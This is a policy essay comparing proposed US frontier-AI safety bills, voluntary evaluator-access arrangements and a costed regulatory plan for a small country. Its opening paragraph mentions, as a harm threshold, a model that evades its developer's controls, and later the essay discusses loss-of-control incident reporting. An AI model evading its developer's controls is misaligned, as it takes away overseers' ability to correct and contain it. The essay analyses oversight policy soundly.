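Anthropic's draft sets a similar harm threshold to the July FRONTIER Act but makes a block much harder to obtain. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Evaluators who find an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce would then have to petition a court to block the model, and the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).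 The court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, given how the government treated it in 2026. But a cyberattack can spread in hours, and a court may need weeks. The July FRONTIER Act handles this better by letting the government act first for a limited time and requiring it to defend the decision afterwards.

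Anthropic's draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, with no standards or licence. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The FRONTIER Act carries the same risk because very large developers would choose their own verifiers, but a regulator could revoke a careless verifier's licence. But Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. The company has said it will revise the part on state laws.

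The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external use, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. CAISI could also enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability.

Those growth limits are the part of the bill a country should be most reluctant to adopt alone, because they slow development itself while rivals continue. Some supporters of pacing seem to agree. Whitesides's office cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an *international* effort to develop the tools for pacing.

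Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to halt a model would start almost immediately. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, models would by then handle tasks about 23 times as long. Incident reporting needs no new testing methods, so Congress could start it sooner.

The treatment of state laws has changed most. In July, Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework so far, but said it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined dozens of others in asking the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. The sponsors of the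 SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The July FRONTIER Act went to two House committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), and BillTrack50 lists no later action. All the bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control the committees in both chambers, which helps Trahan and Schiff, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate and to override any veto. In December, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte had not joined the revised version of his bill.

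### What exists without a statute

Some of these measures already operate by agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI test models that companies choose to give them. The June executive order added voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a safety accord. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that a government task force and the companies first agreed on dates for the accord on 3 December.

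By 31 December, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and independent committees to review compliance are due in January. The accord has no penalties and, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, does not fully define the "key areas" that the new controls will monitor. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, has not signed the accord.

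The companies have also given outside evaluators internal access. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

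| Arrangement | Who can check the company | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | Government testers, with the access a company grants | The company or the government |
| White House accord | An auditor that the company hires | Any signatory |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Six METR staff | Anthropic |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Four outside organizations, within an agreed scope | OpenAI |

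METR's access to Anthropic is probably the most credible outside check among these arrangements. METR can see work in progress instead of a finished model, and it can publish what Anthropic would prefer to hide. The accord is weaker because each company hires its own auditor. The government institutes are independent of the companies but may see less.

None of the four is permanent. A company can end its arrangement when its contracts allow, and is most likely to do so when the evaluators become inconvenient. A president could close CAISI, which has no statute of its own. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the June draft would have given it one.

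Voluntary access also leaves out any company that declines. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praises the idea of independent monitors but argues that only legislation can make every company accept them. A short law could do this quickly by requiring each frontier developer to give evaluators the access that Anthropic already gives METR. The companies that have volunteered would pay little extra, and their competitors could no longer save money by refusing.

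### Whether early rules become obsolete or protect large firms

Critics of quick action say that a rushed rule will soon be out of date, which is a serious risk for testing rules in particular. If a law requires audits before anyone knows how to audit a frontier model, the auditors will probably only check paperwork. A government could wait until its testing institute has published a method, but the EU's late standards show how long that can take. A better law would set a firm start date and let the institute issue a temporary list of tests if the full method is not ready.

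Rules on incident reporting and secure storage should go out of date more slowly than rules on testing. Models will still need protection from theft in 2030, even if thieves use different tools. So even if the waiting test supports delaying the testing rules, it may support starting these two now.

The second criticism is that only large companies can afford to comply, as the GDPR studies suggest. The 2026 bills mostly avoid this by exempting smaller developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill's tiers let "smaller innovators" avoid unnecessary red tape. A developer that just reaches the audit tier spends about $333 million a year on AI. If an audit costs $3 million, that is 0.9 percent of this spending, which is annoying but should not drive the developer out of business.

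Large firms can still benefit in less obvious ways. If the government licenses only a few verifiers, the biggest developers may book most of their time, and a newcomer could wait months for an assessment. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report each year on the market for verifiers and their independence. A regulator could also reserve some of the verifiers' time for new entrants. It is harder to deal with large firms' influence on the wording of a law. Anthropic's draft, with its self-certified evaluators and limits on state laws, shows that a company can support regulation and still propose a version that suits it.

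### A country with no frontier developer

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has no frontier developer. Its hospitals, tax office and electricity grid use American models through foreign cloud services, and some local companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. The country cannot make a foreign laboratory delay a release, and if it tried, the laboratory might not offer the model there. It has about €8 million a year to spend.

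The government should begin with incident reporting, because it requires little technical skill and because the government needs to know what is going wrong before it can decide what to test. Operators of essential services, and AI companies with customers in the country, would have to report any break-in or loss of control involving an AI system within 72 hours. One office would receive the reports day and night and pass them to the owners of affected systems. Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email shows why the office matters as much as the deadline. The office's twelve staff would cost €1.2 million, at €100,000 each.

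The second measure is a testing team whose tests an AI system must pass before a public body can buy it for an essential service. The team would cost €5 million, which covers 25 specialists at €120,000 each and €2 million for computing. They would test models in the systems where hospitals and power companies plan to use them, and could share results with larger institutes abroad. Tying the tests to purchasing avoids the risk of delaying releases to the general public. The team can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission. If it found that one of these models exceeded a hacking threshold, operators would have a shorter deadline to install security fixes.

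Third, the government should give itself the power to order essential services to stop using a dangerous AI system. An order would last 30 days, could be renewed only on new evidence, and could be appealed. The remaining €1.8 million would pay for backup plans and yearly exercises, because even a justified order would disrupt a hospital that cannot work without the model. This measure comes last because officials need the reports and the testers to judge when to use it, and because a threat to cut off a supplier has little credibility until the backups work.

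The country can leave a storage rule for later because it has no frontier weights to protect. If an American company began storing its weights in a local data centre, that rule should become the top priority. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act would make little sense in so small a market.

The three measures cost 40 cents per person a year. Preventing one €80 million failure every ten years would cover that cost, and none of the measures requires action by the United States, China or the European Union.
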